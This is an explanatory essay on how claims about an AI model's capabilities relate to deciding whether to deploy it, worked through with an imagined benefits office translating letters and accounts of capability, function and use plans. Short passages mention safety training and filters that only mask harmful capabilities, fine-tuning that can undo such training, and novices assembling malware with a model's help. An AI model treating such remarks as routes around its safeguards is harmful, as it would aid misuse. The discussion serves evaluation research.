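# From what an AI model can do to whether to deploy it in a given setting

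## The step from "it can do this" to "we may use it here"

An AI model's capabilities are the things it can do, such as translating a letter, writing a program or finding a tumour on a scan. Deploying the model means using it in a particular setting, on real cases, for people who depend on the result. Developers, buyers and governments often go straight from capability to deployment. They reason that if a model can do a kind of task, and an organisation has tasks of that kind, the organisation may use the model.

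The step has become more tempting as models have become more general. Older predictive models each did one job, such as scoring loan applications, so a buyer knew from the start what the model was for. Generative models, which produce text, code or images on request, have no fixed job. Balayn, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, observe that people mostly try to work out such a model's uses by testing it for broad abilities, and then often present the scores as evidence of everything it could be used for. They object that a good score in mathematical reasoning may reveal little about the tasks people will bring to the model. In the 111 developer documents they examined, potential uses came up more often than actual ones. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI brief for policymakers, describes a related change: researchers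 once ran standard tests mainly to see whether their methods were improving, but many people now treat the scores as a measure of usefulness, often without evidence that the two are related.

### The words for the parts

Using "the AI" to mean several different things causes a lot of confusion. The examples in the table all come from one imagined case, a public office that pays benefits and wants to send claimants letters in their own languages.

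| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network itself, with its particular architecture and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) | A general language model to which a company sells access |
| Fine-tuned model | A model whose parameters further training has changed | The same model after extra training on old benefits letters and their translations |
| Scaffold | The software around a model: prompts (written instructions), tools, memory, retrieval of documents, filters, and the loop that lets it act | A program that puts each letter into a fixed prompt and checks that every date survives |
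| Agent | A model in a scaffold that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal | A system that finds untranslated letters in the office's files, translates them and queues them for posting |
| Configuration | One fixed combination of model, scaffold, data sources and safeguards | The March version of the model with the office's prompt, glossary and privacy filter |
| Workflow | A configuration together with the people and procedures that use and check it | That set-up plus a bilingual clerk who reads each translation before it goes out |
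| Benchmark | A standard set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them | Two thousand news sentences with reference translations |
| Deployment | Putting a configuration to work on real cases | The first translated letters reach claimants |

The meanings of these terms vary, especially "agent", which has no widely accepted definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent by a loop in which it acts, takes in the outcome and adapts its strategy. It classes anything without that loop as a prompt or an "LLM workflow" (LLM stands for large language model). Unlike a workflow in the table, an LLM workflow doesn't include people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI system" for roughly what the table calls a configuration, a model joined to other components such as a user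 interface or a content filter. Anyone reading a test score therefore has to find out which of these was tested.

### The argument and its missing premises

Suppose the benefits office sends 4,000 letters a month to people who read little or no English. The letters ask for documents, announce decisions and set deadlines for renewal or appeal. The manager learns of a model with excellent scores on translation benchmarks and reasons as follows:

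1. The model can translate English into the claimants' languages.
2. The office needs its letters in those languages.
3. So the office may have the model translate its letters.

Real offices are close to this position. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice encouraged federal agencies to use AI where they need translations, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). USDR's *AI Translation Assistants for Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (2024), a toolkit for state agencies, shows staff how to set up an English-Spanish assistant without coding.

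The manager's two premises can both be true and the conclusion false. The argument also needs at least these:

- The thing tested is the thing deployed.
- The office's cases and conditions match those of the test.
- People will use the system as intended.
- Doing the task achieves the office's goal.
- The remaining errors and costs are acceptable, compared with the alternatives.

The deployed system can differ from the tested one without anybody noticing. The testers gave the model one passage at a time. The office's supplier adds its own prompt and a filter that strips out names, chooses a cheaper setting, and moves to a new version of the model in spring. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) discusses the assumption that a model's answers to a questionnaire reveal how an agent built on it will behave. It calls this assumption "scaffold-generalization"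 and judges it strong and unsubstantiated. A scaffold feeds the model a larger and more complex stream of inputs than a questionnaire does, and structures the model's planning. The paper is about safety tests and presents its evidence as preliminary, but longer and messier inputs could make a translation worse too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists two things that specify what was tested: the system's identity, which covers its version, its architecture and parameters where known, and any fine-tuning, and its operational context, which includes settings, tools and computing budget.

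Even with an identical configuration, the office's letters may be harder to translate than the test sentences. News sentences contain few case numbers, half-filled templates or terms of benefits law, and a single score for "translation" averages over languages. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Google Translate's accuracy on hospital discharge instructions was 94% for Spanish, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Those figures are too old to describe current models, but the unevenness between languages has persisted. When linguists tried out newer language models for Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, one of them reported that every model gave less accurate answers in Kurdish than in English, and that some of the Kurdish was unusable. An office that wants an agent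 instead of a plain translator will have trouble finding any test that fits. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) analysed more than 1,300 benchmark papers and found no single benchmark that was realistic, specific to the public sector, based on whole processes and scored with suitable metrics.

The plan also has a clerk read each translation. After three months of nearly flawless letters, the clerk may start skimming them, and may skip them in a busy week. Something similar already happens with human interpreters. Chi-Ser Tran, a legal aid attorney in Philadelphia, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that service providers sometimes use Google Translate instead of the telephone interpreters they are supposed to call, because calling means dialing in, entering a code and waiting.

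The office's goal is for claimants to answer in time and keep the benefits they are entitled to, and translation is only a means to that. A faithful translation of a confusing letter is still confusing, and a claimant who understands the letter may ring a number where staff speak only English. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and system meet the needs of users or society. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes validation as answering the question "did I build the right system?" A translation score can help with verification at most. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), a guide for people who fund or run social programmes, warns that data on engagement and technical performance cannot by themselves show that outcomes improve.

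Errors and costs only make sense when compared with what the office would otherwise do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model makes a serious mistake in 2% of letters, or 80 of the 4,000. Human translators make one in 0.5%, but the budget covers only 1,000 letters, so 5 go out wrong and 3,000 go out in English. If one in five people who cannot read a letter misses the deadline in it, 600 people miss a deadline because their letter was in English. Using the model is then far better, even if every one of its 80 mistakes also causes a missed deadline. If the office could afford 4,000 human translations, they would be the better choice, with 20 bad letters against the model's 80, even though the model's ability is the same in both cases.

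Leaving letters in English harms people who don't read it well. A fact sheet from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2026) cites an Illinois study in which people with limited English were over five times more likely to lose Medicaid, the public health insurance, at renewal, partly because they did not understand the English letters. In FedScoop's *How to use machine translation responsibly in government*, Abigail Haddad, a former machine-learning engineer at the Department of Homeland Security, writes that some agencies are choosing between unevaluated machine translation and no translation.

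An error count also doesn't show how hard the mistakes are for readers to detect. Someone who can't read English knows to look for help with an English letter, but may not notice a mistake in a fluent translation. In 2021, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, the machine translation on the Virginia health department's website turned the statement that a Covid vaccine was "not required" into Spanish for "not necessary". Nothing in the Spanish would have warned a reader. For the health programmes it regulates, the US health department requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights or benefits. Where that rule applies, the office cannot send out the model's letters without this review.

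A failed premise need not end the project. If the model is weak in Armenian, the office can use it for Spanish and pay a translator for Armenian. If the clerk cannot read everything, the clerk can start with the letters that set deadlines. Haddad advises testing on samples of the agency's own documents, comparing several machine systems with human translators, and repeating the tests after deployment.

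### Can it, will it, should we

People often hear three questions in "Can it translate our letters?" The first is about capability, or whether the model gets such a letter right under some suitable conditions. The second is about propensity, or how often the model gets letters right with this template and these languages. Two models can both be capable of copying deadlines even if one drops the year one time in ten and the other never does, and that difference matters a great deal to the office. The third is whether the office should use the model, which depends partly on its duties, its budget and its other options.

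Some definitions of "can it" include part of "will it". *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, defines a model's capabilities as what it can "reliably perform, given specified inputs and conditions", which covers much of "will it". Other people say a model can do a task if it succeeds once with the best available prompt. Two experts can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model can do the job, which is one reason the meaning of "can" needs separate analysis.

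Different evidence suits each question. Carro and colleagues distinguish capability evaluations from impact evaluations, which treat the AI's help as an intervention, as a medical trial treats a drug, and measure what it changes for people. Benchmarks are quicker and cheaper. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance, the US standards institute NIST expects such tests to inform purchasing decisions and finds them especially useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) are more critical, arguing in *The Law of Evaluation* that static benchmarks and internal demonstrations reveal little about real-world performance or about who gains and who loses. Both views can be right for the benefits office. A very poor Armenian score is a good reason to drop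 that model for Armenian, but a high score mainly justifies a trial on the office's own letters. Testing experts use a validity argument to set out how far a test result supports a particular use.

### What a developer's claim leaves open

Developers' own pages are mostly about capability. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November 2026, presents it as the company's most capable generally available model for technical fields. Anthropic says it can work on ambiguous engineering problems for days, coordinate hundreds of subagents (other agents that it directs) and build financial reports that could take a week of effort. The page supports these claims with a table of benchmark scores, including 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, against 31.4% for the model's predecessor.

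That is a large advance, but a firm can learn little from it about the particular workflow it wants to automate, because the average does not show whether that work resembles the tasks that went well or the ones that went badly. Unless otherwise noted, the scores come from each model's highest available effort setting, which a customer watching costs may not choose. The cybersecurity and protein design scores are for Mythos 5.2, a restricted version, so they do not describe the configuration that a buyer of Fable 5.2 gets. None of the listed benchmarks tests translation. For most everyday coding and knowledge work, Anthropic itself advises customers to start with Claude Opus 5.5 rather than its most capable model.

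A claim about what a model can do may also come from its use in a particular setting. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed on a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had carried out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This evidence is stronger because it comes from actual use, but another company would still want to know what automatic tests Stripe already had, who reviewed the changes, and how many its engineers later had to undo.

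Greater capability can count against deploying a model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 page states that the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are advanced enough for somebody to misuse them in wide-reaching cyberattacks or in building dangerous weapons. Anthropic therefore blocks or limits the model in those areas, sends many such queries to less capable models, and requires security teams and life scientists to apply for fuller access. The skill that makes the model valuable to a hospital's security staff is also the reason Anthropic withholds that skill from the general public. The benefits office faces a smaller version of this problem. An agent that can open case files and send post could translate the letters without help from staff, but it could also send one claimant's medical details to another. A plain translator with no access to the files or the post cannot do that,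 so it may be the better choice for this office.

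## What it means to say that a model can do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding at Stanford and Nathaniel Sharadin at the University of Hong Kong work out one meaning of "can" in detail. They apply ideas from a long debate about human abilities to AI models, without assuming that a model has a mind or intentions. Saying that a thing can do something need not imply either, as when people say that warmer air can hold more moisture.

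A generic capability is something a model can do under some suitable conditions. "This model can translate" is a generic claim, as is "Jian can hit a home run." The claim "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is not generic, because it is about one occasion.

### Queries and conditions

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, a tester must choose some vases and decide what counts as a correct answer. Harding and Sharadin call each vase a query and the rule for judging the answer a success condition. Together these operationalise the ability, which means they turn it into something a tester can observe. To operationalise "adding two-digit numbers", a tester can use pairs of two-digit numbers as queries and count an output as a success when it equals their sum.

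A tester can choose unsuitable test cases. For example, Kevin's results with Yuan vases are weak evidence of his skill with Ming vases unless the two kinds are much alike. The right cases also depend on the purpose of the test. A company that will use a model to sort reviews of romantic comedies into favourable and unfavourable should test it mostly on such reviews. Harding and Sharadin therefore refuse to define a capability by a benchmark, which fixes one set of queries and one scoring rule in advance. Many abilities, such as organising a particular person's calendar, also have no benchmark.

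Kevin's results also depend on background conditions such as the light, how long he may look at each vase and whether he may pick it up. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and parameters alone, so its background conditions include the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the network processes), the method of choosing each next unit, any hidden instructions and any content filter. The prompt is also a background condition. The query (23, 34) becomes an input only when somebody puts it into a question such as "What is 23 + 34?", and a different wording can change the answer. Carro and colleagues adopted this division between model and background conditions in their evaluation framework, which therefore lists a system's identity separately from its operational context.

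### Luck, bad light and memory

Harding and Sharadin make three demands of any account of capability. It should require reliability, separate competence from performance, and exclude success by coincidence.

One correct verdict from Kevin could be a lucky guess, so an ability has to show up across a range of cases. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every unit of text at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any correct answer that a real model produces, yet it can do almost nothing. How much reliability is enough depends on the ability, and with hate speech, a single output may be too many. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning affects reasoning, defines capability by reliability alone. Under its definition, a model has the capability to solve a problem if its probability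 of success, within a fixed computing budget, reaches a chosen threshold. This excludes lucky guesses but not a model that gets the right answer every time for the wrong reason.

Competence is an ability, and performance is how well it comes out on a given occasion. A person may perform worse in dim light without losing any expertise, and a model may likewise fail because of a test's format. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether language models track subject-verb agreement. Hu and Frank asked the models which of two sentences was better English and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. The probabilities often gave better results, because answering a question about grammar is an additional task beyond tracking it. In another case, people had outperformed language models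 on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When a researcher added a few examples to the models' prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the distinction to warn against two opposite errors: reading human traits into a model too readily, and dismissing a capacity because the model does not achieve it in a human way. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions", so an office manager buying a model also has to ask who will supply those conditions.

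Kevin might also get every vase right with no skill at detecting forgeries. He may have seen them all before with their labels and memorised which were forgeries. Or he may be picking out the most worn vases, which in this batch happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin report that language models have done both. BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from others, largely by relying on simple cues such as shared words. Its results fell when researchers wrote examples in which those cues were misleading. GPT-4 had memorised most of a collection of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers use to test causal reasoning.

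### Adding "if it tried"

Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people who build and test models use a simple definition, which they call the orthodox analysis. A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the queries. Under this definition, one lucky answer is not enough, and failure in dim light or under a bad prompt does not count against the ability. But the definition also makes the Kevin who memorised the vases an expert on forgeries, because in good light and with time to look he is right about every vase in the test, even though he can only guess about a vase he has never seen.

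Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis of model abilities (CAMA) adapts an idea from the early twentieth century, when philosophers began to analyse "she can do it" as roughly "she would do it if she tried". On CAMA, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across the queries when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. In rough symbols, Pr(success | attempt, B) must be high for some conditions B.

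Harding and Sharadin say the model is "trying" when it produces such an output, and mean nothing more by the word. This kind of explanation is useful because it predicts what the model would output under slightly different conditions, which gives them a behavioural test. An output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when something relevant to the task changes, but stays the same when something irrelevant does.

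Suppose a model has answered 57 to each of three prompts. The table gives the replies a tester should expect after small changes to the prompts.

| Original prompt | Reply after changing 23 to 24 | Reply after changing "+" to "plus" | Is it an attempt to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| An order to output 57 whatever the question, then "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 | 57 | No, because the numbers make no difference |
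| An order to output a random number from 50 to 60, then "What is 23 + 34?" | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | No, because the answer varies when the sum does not |

The tester can also check directly whether the model is only repeating the number in the order. If it is, changing that number to 51 should make the model answer 51. In the random-number case, a single rewording would still produce 57 about one time in eleven, so the tester should try several rewordings. A model that answers 56, and then 57 when 23 becomes 24, is attempting to add, even though its answers are wrong.

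The full protocol has five steps:

1. Choose an operationalisation and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps under each.
3. Turn every query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Decide whether each output was an attempt, using a test registered in advance, and throw away the outputs that were not.
5. Conclude that the model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain. If there is no such set, conclude that it lacks the capability.

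Throwing outputs away removes refusals as well as memorised answers, because a model that declines to explain how to build a bomb has not tried to explain it. On Harding and Sharadin's account, safety training with human feedback usually makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often without making its attempts any worse. Putting worked examples in a prompt makes the model more likely to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

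For someone who has to use a model's outputs, the ones the protocol discards matter as much as the rest. Suppose a model is given 1,000 letters to translate. It attempts 600, gets 594 of them right, and summarises the other 400 instead. The protocol counts only the attempts, so it gives the model a 99% success rate, but an office relying on the model would have 406 letters it could not send. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence for a capability weakens as attempts become fewer, and they recommend reporting how often the model attempts the task.

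### When only one setting matters

An employer usually cares about something narrower than generic capability, which Harding and Sharadin call a deployment-specific ability. To evaluate it, a tester follows the same protocol but uses queries that resemble those of the setting and a success condition that tolerates only as much inaccuracy as the setting does. The tester also holds fixed any conditions that nobody in the setting can vary. For example, a person who uses a commercial chatbot through a website can reword the prompt but cannot alter the content filter, and a customer who picks questions from a fixed menu cannot even reword the prompt. When checking for attempts, the tester makes only changes that could occur in the setting, so if every letter at the benefits office is in English, the model's response to a French one is irrelevant.

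So Kevin can still pick out forgeries for an auctioneer who handles only vases he has memorised, although he has no general ability to detect them. Similarly, a model that has memorised its test data can be useful where every case is one it has memorised. Suppose the benefits office uses forty standard letters, a small model has memorised a good Armenian version of each, and a program fills in the names and dates. The model cannot translate into Armenian, but it gives the office every translation it needs until a change in the law requires a forty-first letter.

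A capable model can also fail because of its surroundings. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that perfectly blocks one kind of harmful output. The model keeps its generic capability, since it would produce the output if someone removed the filter, but the model and filter together lack the ability. Philosophers call this masking. A standard example is a vase in thick bubble wrap, which is breakable in the generic sense but can't be broken while wrapped. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that real filters let some harmful outputs through. Filters can mask useful abilities just as easily. One that blocks messages about medical conditions would stop the benefits office from translating its letters about disability claims, however good the model is.

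Generic capability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for success in a particular setting. A model has a generic capability if there are conditions under which it succeeds on typical queries. Someone still has to show that the setting provides those conditions and that the model's success extends to the queries that come up there. The memorising model can succeed without the generic capability, but only as long as the setting stays the same.

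Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison of capabilities gives each model the conditions in which it does best, because a prompt that suits one model may hamper another. HELM, a large evaluation project, by contrast used the same prompts for every model. Harding and Sharadin's method suits an office whose staff can tune prompts. An office that will use one fixed prompt with whichever model it buys would learn more from testing the models with that prompt, even if the most capable model comes second.

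### Where the account comes under strain

The behavioural test is cruder than the definition behind it. Suppose a model multiplies whenever anyone asks it to add. It answers 782 to 23 + 34, 816 when 24 replaces 23, and 782 again when "plus" replaces "+". The output changes with the numbers but not with the wording, as the test requires, so the model counts as trying to add and failing, when it is succeeding at multiplication. CAMA itself avoids this mistake because it depends on the best explanation of the output, and multiplication explains 782 better than addition does, but the tester has to think of multiplication as a possible explanation.

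One of the other limits Harding and Sharadin list affects the benefits office. In translation, any change to the text may matter to the task, so a tester has few irrelevant changes to try. The tester can still reword the instruction around the letter, but two good translations of a letter seldom match word for word, so "the same output" would have to mean something looser than identical wording.

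Behaviour also doesn't settle what a model is trying to do. If two processes would produce the same outputs in all conditions, no behavioural test can tell them apart, and Harding and Sharadin expect that some cases will require looking inside the model. How much this matters depends on what "can" is taken to mean. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it could not handle new cases, whereas a model with a general method is competent even if no human adds that way. Harding and Sharadin allow that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would be fair to call him able to detect forgeries. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a table could cover every case. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a model uses a table or a general method only if the model might have to add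 larger numbers.

Another difficulty dates from the 1960s, when the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer pointed out that "she would do it if she tried" can be true of someone who is unable to try, and who therefore seems unable to do it. A woman terrified of snakes might easily pick one up if she tried, but be unable to try. Similarly, a model's safety training might be so thorough that no prompt ever leads it to attempt hate speech. Perhaps the model would succeed if it did try, in which case it has the ability according to CAMA, even though the training seems to have removed it.

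Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether "if it tried" has a definite answer in such a case, but they offer a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues' work on human agency. The model must have some action practically available to it that would lead it to do the task if it tried that action. For a text-only model, they suggest measuring availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as the action. This deals with the counterexample, but it brings the probability of acting into the definition of "can", after they had separated what a model can do from how often it does it. The repair also gives little practical help to a developer who wants to say that training has removed a dangerous capability, because nobody can try every prompt, and Harding and Sharadin note that further fine-tuning easily undoes this kind of training.

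### What "reasoning" refers to

Applying CAMA requires first specifying a task and an operationalisation. This is easy for addition but harder for capabilities such as reasoning or morality, because people disagree about what those words cover. The philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben considers such capabilities in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), which compares three accounts from psychology of what connects a test to the trait it is supposed to measure.

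The causal account requires that the trait exist and cause the scores. Freiesleben finds this hard to defend for language models, since research into their inner workings has so far mainly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular city or a mathematical operation. The inferential account requires that the evidence support the conclusions people draw from a score. He objects that this leaves the trait itself underdescribed. He prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, in which a term like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network" of relations to tasks and other abilities.

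Freiesleben's example uses a network from a leading theory of human cognitive abilities. In that theory, reasoning is a weighted combination of tasks such as continuing number sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. It should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the scores, and check across many models whether the expected correlations appear. If a model scored extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the benchmarks or the network would be wrong. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because revising the network changes what "reasoning" means.

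Freiesleben cites Harding and Sharadin only in passing, but his argument exposes a gap in theirs. Their test for whether a model is trying to do a task depends on knowing which changes to an input matter to the task, and for a contested ability, that requires a theory of the ability. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute that shows the problem. Language models did well on puzzles in which ABC turns into ABE and the solver must change MNO in the same way. The models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and the two concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that the shuffled version requires counting letters, which the models did badly without a tool. Running the same puzzles more times would not settle whether counting is part of analogical reasoning.

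One weakness of the network is that it comes from research on people, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may occupy a different place among a model's abilities. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) are more cautious in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, warning that how language models' "cognition" works, and whether it is comparable with ours, remains elusive. A manager can often avoid this problem by naming the ability in plain terms, such as "copies every deadline correctly into Armenian", which requires no theory of intelligence. A theory is necessary when someone uses a score for a broad ability to predict something else, but it is not enough. Freiesleben writes that anyone who uses a reasoning score to choose a model for filling in tax forms must verify that the score correlates strongly with skill at that task.

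### Measuring more than the best case

Other recent accounts pay more attention to how performance varies with conditions. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, stable features of a system that consist in what it would do in various circumstances. A glass, for example, has the disposition of fragility because it would break if someone dropped it, whether or not anyone does. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats dispositions as related to abilities but nominally distinct from them.) Voudouris and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a disposition by stating which features of the context they expect to matter, varying those features systematically, and charting how behaviour changes.

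Such a chart would be more useful to a buyer than CAMA's verdict, which requires only one set of conditions in which attempts succeed. The chart also shows how quickly success declines as conditions move away from that best case, and a buyer can look up the conditions that resemble the intended setting. It would not reveal the memoriser unless the researchers varied how familiar the cases were, so the requirement that success be no coincidence is still needed.

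*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, similarly measures how likely a model is to complete a task when the tester supplies correct answers to the earlier steps the task depends on, no answers, or wrong answers. The paper calls these intrinsic, natural and resilience capability, respectively. For the benefits office, an earlier step might be finding the right term for each benefit. A model could translate very well with a correct glossary and badly with the office's out-of-date one, and the statement that it "can translate" would cover both cases.

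Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is not evidence of a capability at all until someone states a theory of what the capability is. They set out several theories from the testing of people and favour none of them. In the simplest, a score is true ability plus random error, and the errors cancel out over a long enough test. Jo and Wilson object that this fails for AI models, and propose in its place:

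observed score = ability + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

The middle three effects are systematic. If the supplier's hidden instructions make a model worse at copying dates, they do so in every letter, so checking 4,000 letters instead of 400 will not average the effect away. It will only give a more precise measure of the model under those instructions. The office needs that score if it will use the same instructions, but a researcher who wants to measure the underlying ability has to vary them.

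### When the user can do it too

Harding and Sharadin leave open when a model's capability gives its user an ability. They observe that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model even if the model cannot do so itself. The model might supply fragments of code, for instance, while the programmers run them, read the error messages and ask again.

A model can also have an ability that its user cannot use. Anyone can press six digits on a safe's keypad, but a person who does not know the code cannot open it. A prompt that brings out a capability may be like the code. CAMA requires that suitable conditions exist, and they can exist even if nobody at the office knows what they are.

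The conditional could naturally be extended to the person using the model. A user can do a task with a model if, in the conditions of their actual work, they would reliably succeed if they tried. Those conditions include the user's skill, time and means of checking, and only trials with real users can show how often these are good enough. Suppose a model makes one serious mistake in every fifty letters, in both Spanish and Armenian. A clerk who reads Spanish well and has time to check can catch the Spanish mistakes, and so can reliably produce good Spanish letters with the model even though the model can't do so alone. If the clerk reads no Armenian, the Armenian letters will be sent with their mistakes uncorrected.

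## From capability to reason for use: instrumental functions and use plans

A model's capability gives people a reason to use it only when combined with facts about them, such as what they want and how they will handle the output. Philosophers of technology have long studied this combination under the name "function", mostly using screwdrivers, cars and aspirin as examples.

### How a function differs from a capability

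In *Capabilities*, Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024) define "capability" and "function" precisely, so that databases in fields such as medicine, manufacturing and defence can use the terms consistently. Under their definitions, a capability is a disposition that some organism or group of organisms has or had an interest in seeing realised, and a function is a disposition that helps to explain why its bearer exists. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive, and a heater has the function of heating because somebody designed it to heat.

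Every function is therefore a capability, since a designer who makes a thing to do something has an interest in its doing it. But not every capability is a function. A flathead screwdriver can open paint cans, and people have an interest in opening them, so this is one of its capabilities, but nobody made the screwdriver for that. Similarly, engineers use a car engine's capability to warm the cabin with its spare heat, although producing that heat is not part of the engine's function.

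By this standard, translating benefits letters is probably a capability of a general language model and not a function, because its developer did not build it in order to translate them. (Strictly, Beverley and colleagues attribute capabilities to the hardware running a program, since the program itself is only a pattern that people can copy.)

This kind of function claim is about a thing's origin, so it is of limited help to someone deciding whether to use the thing. Beverley and colleagues accept that a Betamax player keeps its function of playing Betamax tapes even if nobody wants to play one anymore. So an artifact can have a function without giving anyone a reason to use it. Conversely, if the model would translate the benefits office's letters well, the office has a reason to use it, whatever the developer intended.

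### Function claims as knowledge for users

In 2009 the philosopher Jesse Hughes introduced the idea of an instrumental function to describe how people reason from a claim about a thing's function to an action. Most philosophers had studied functions as explanations, especially in biology. If someone wants to get into a shed but has lost the key to its padlock, learning that bolt cutters remove padlocks gives them a means, and they can now plan a way in.

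"Bolt cutters can cut steel" is too little to plan with. The practical claim, in a reconstruction that doesn't follow Hughes's own wording, has four parts:

- a type of artifact
- an end, which is a state of affairs that somebody may want
- a use plan, the actions by which people are to reach that end with the artifact
- the contexts in which the plan works

A function claim states that normal examples of a type bring about a particular end reliably enough when people use them by a particular plan in particular contexts. The end makes the claim goal-directed, or teleological. Bolt cutters can do many things, including hold down papers, and a function claim identifies something they are good for. Because the claim is about the type, it also helps a buyer who has never tried the particular pair in the shop.

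Hughes defines malfunction as follows: a token, or individual item, malfunctions when it cannot perform as well as normal tokens of its type. The head of a normal hammer stays on when it strikes a nail, so a hammer that loses its head at the first blow is malfunctioning. A single failure often proves nothing, because normal tokens may also fail occasionally. If a normal installation of the office's translation system makes a serious mistake in 2% of letters, chance alone would produce four or more mistakes in a batch of 100 about one time in seven, and seven or more only about one time in 240. An office that found seven should therefore suspect a fault, although no finite run of failures could prove one.

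Hughes's definition sets a modest standard. If every installation makes serious mistakes in 2% of letters, then the office's 2% is normal, and the supplier can truthfully report that nothing is wrong. The office still has to decide whether 2% is good enough. Franssen, a philosopher at Delft, ties such judgements more directly to that decision. On his account, calling a drill good means that a user who wants the relevant outcome has a reason to use it, and calling it malfunctioning means that the user has a reason not to.

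### Use plans

The idea of a use plan comes from two other Dutch philosophers, Vermaas and Houkes (2003), who argue in *Developing Plans of Use* that designers mainly construct plans by which people can reach their goals, and then communicate them. The plan for a blow-dryer includes plugging it in, moving it about while rubbing one's hair, switching it off and putting it back. Engineers usually describe designing as turning a required function into the description of an object, but on this account describing the object is one part of the work. The crew of a new nuclear power station, for example, needs more than a statement that the station makes electricity and a manual listing its components. They also need training, which is a way of communicating the plan.

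Vermaas and Houkes reconstruct rational use as seven steps:

1. The user wants some goal and believes it has not yet come about.
2. The user believes that a certain plan, which involves the artifact, will bring it about.
3. The user believes that the physical circumstances support the plan.
4. The user believes that he or she has the necessary skills.
5. The user carries out the plan.
6. The user compares the outcome with the goal.
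7. The user decides whether the goal has come about and, if it hasn't, may repeat the plan, change the goal or choose another plan.

They present the steps as a justification that a reasonable user could give afterwards, not as a description of what people think while drying their hair. A manager who knows only that the model can translate has support for just part of step 2.

*Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) makes functions depend on plans. A person is justified in ascribing a function to an item, relative to a plan, if they meet three conditions. First, they must believe that the item has the relevant capacity and that the plan works partly because of that capacity. Second, they must be able to justify those beliefs. Third, they must either have communicated the plan and the beliefs to others, as a designer does, or have received them from the designer, as an ordinary user does.

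One object can therefore have several functions. People take aspirin occasionally in a high dose to relieve pain and daily in a low dose to prevent blood clots. Even if the tablets are identical, a doctor needs to tell the patient what the aspirin is for and how to take it, not just that it works. A supplier of a language model likewise needs to say what the model works for and how to use it.

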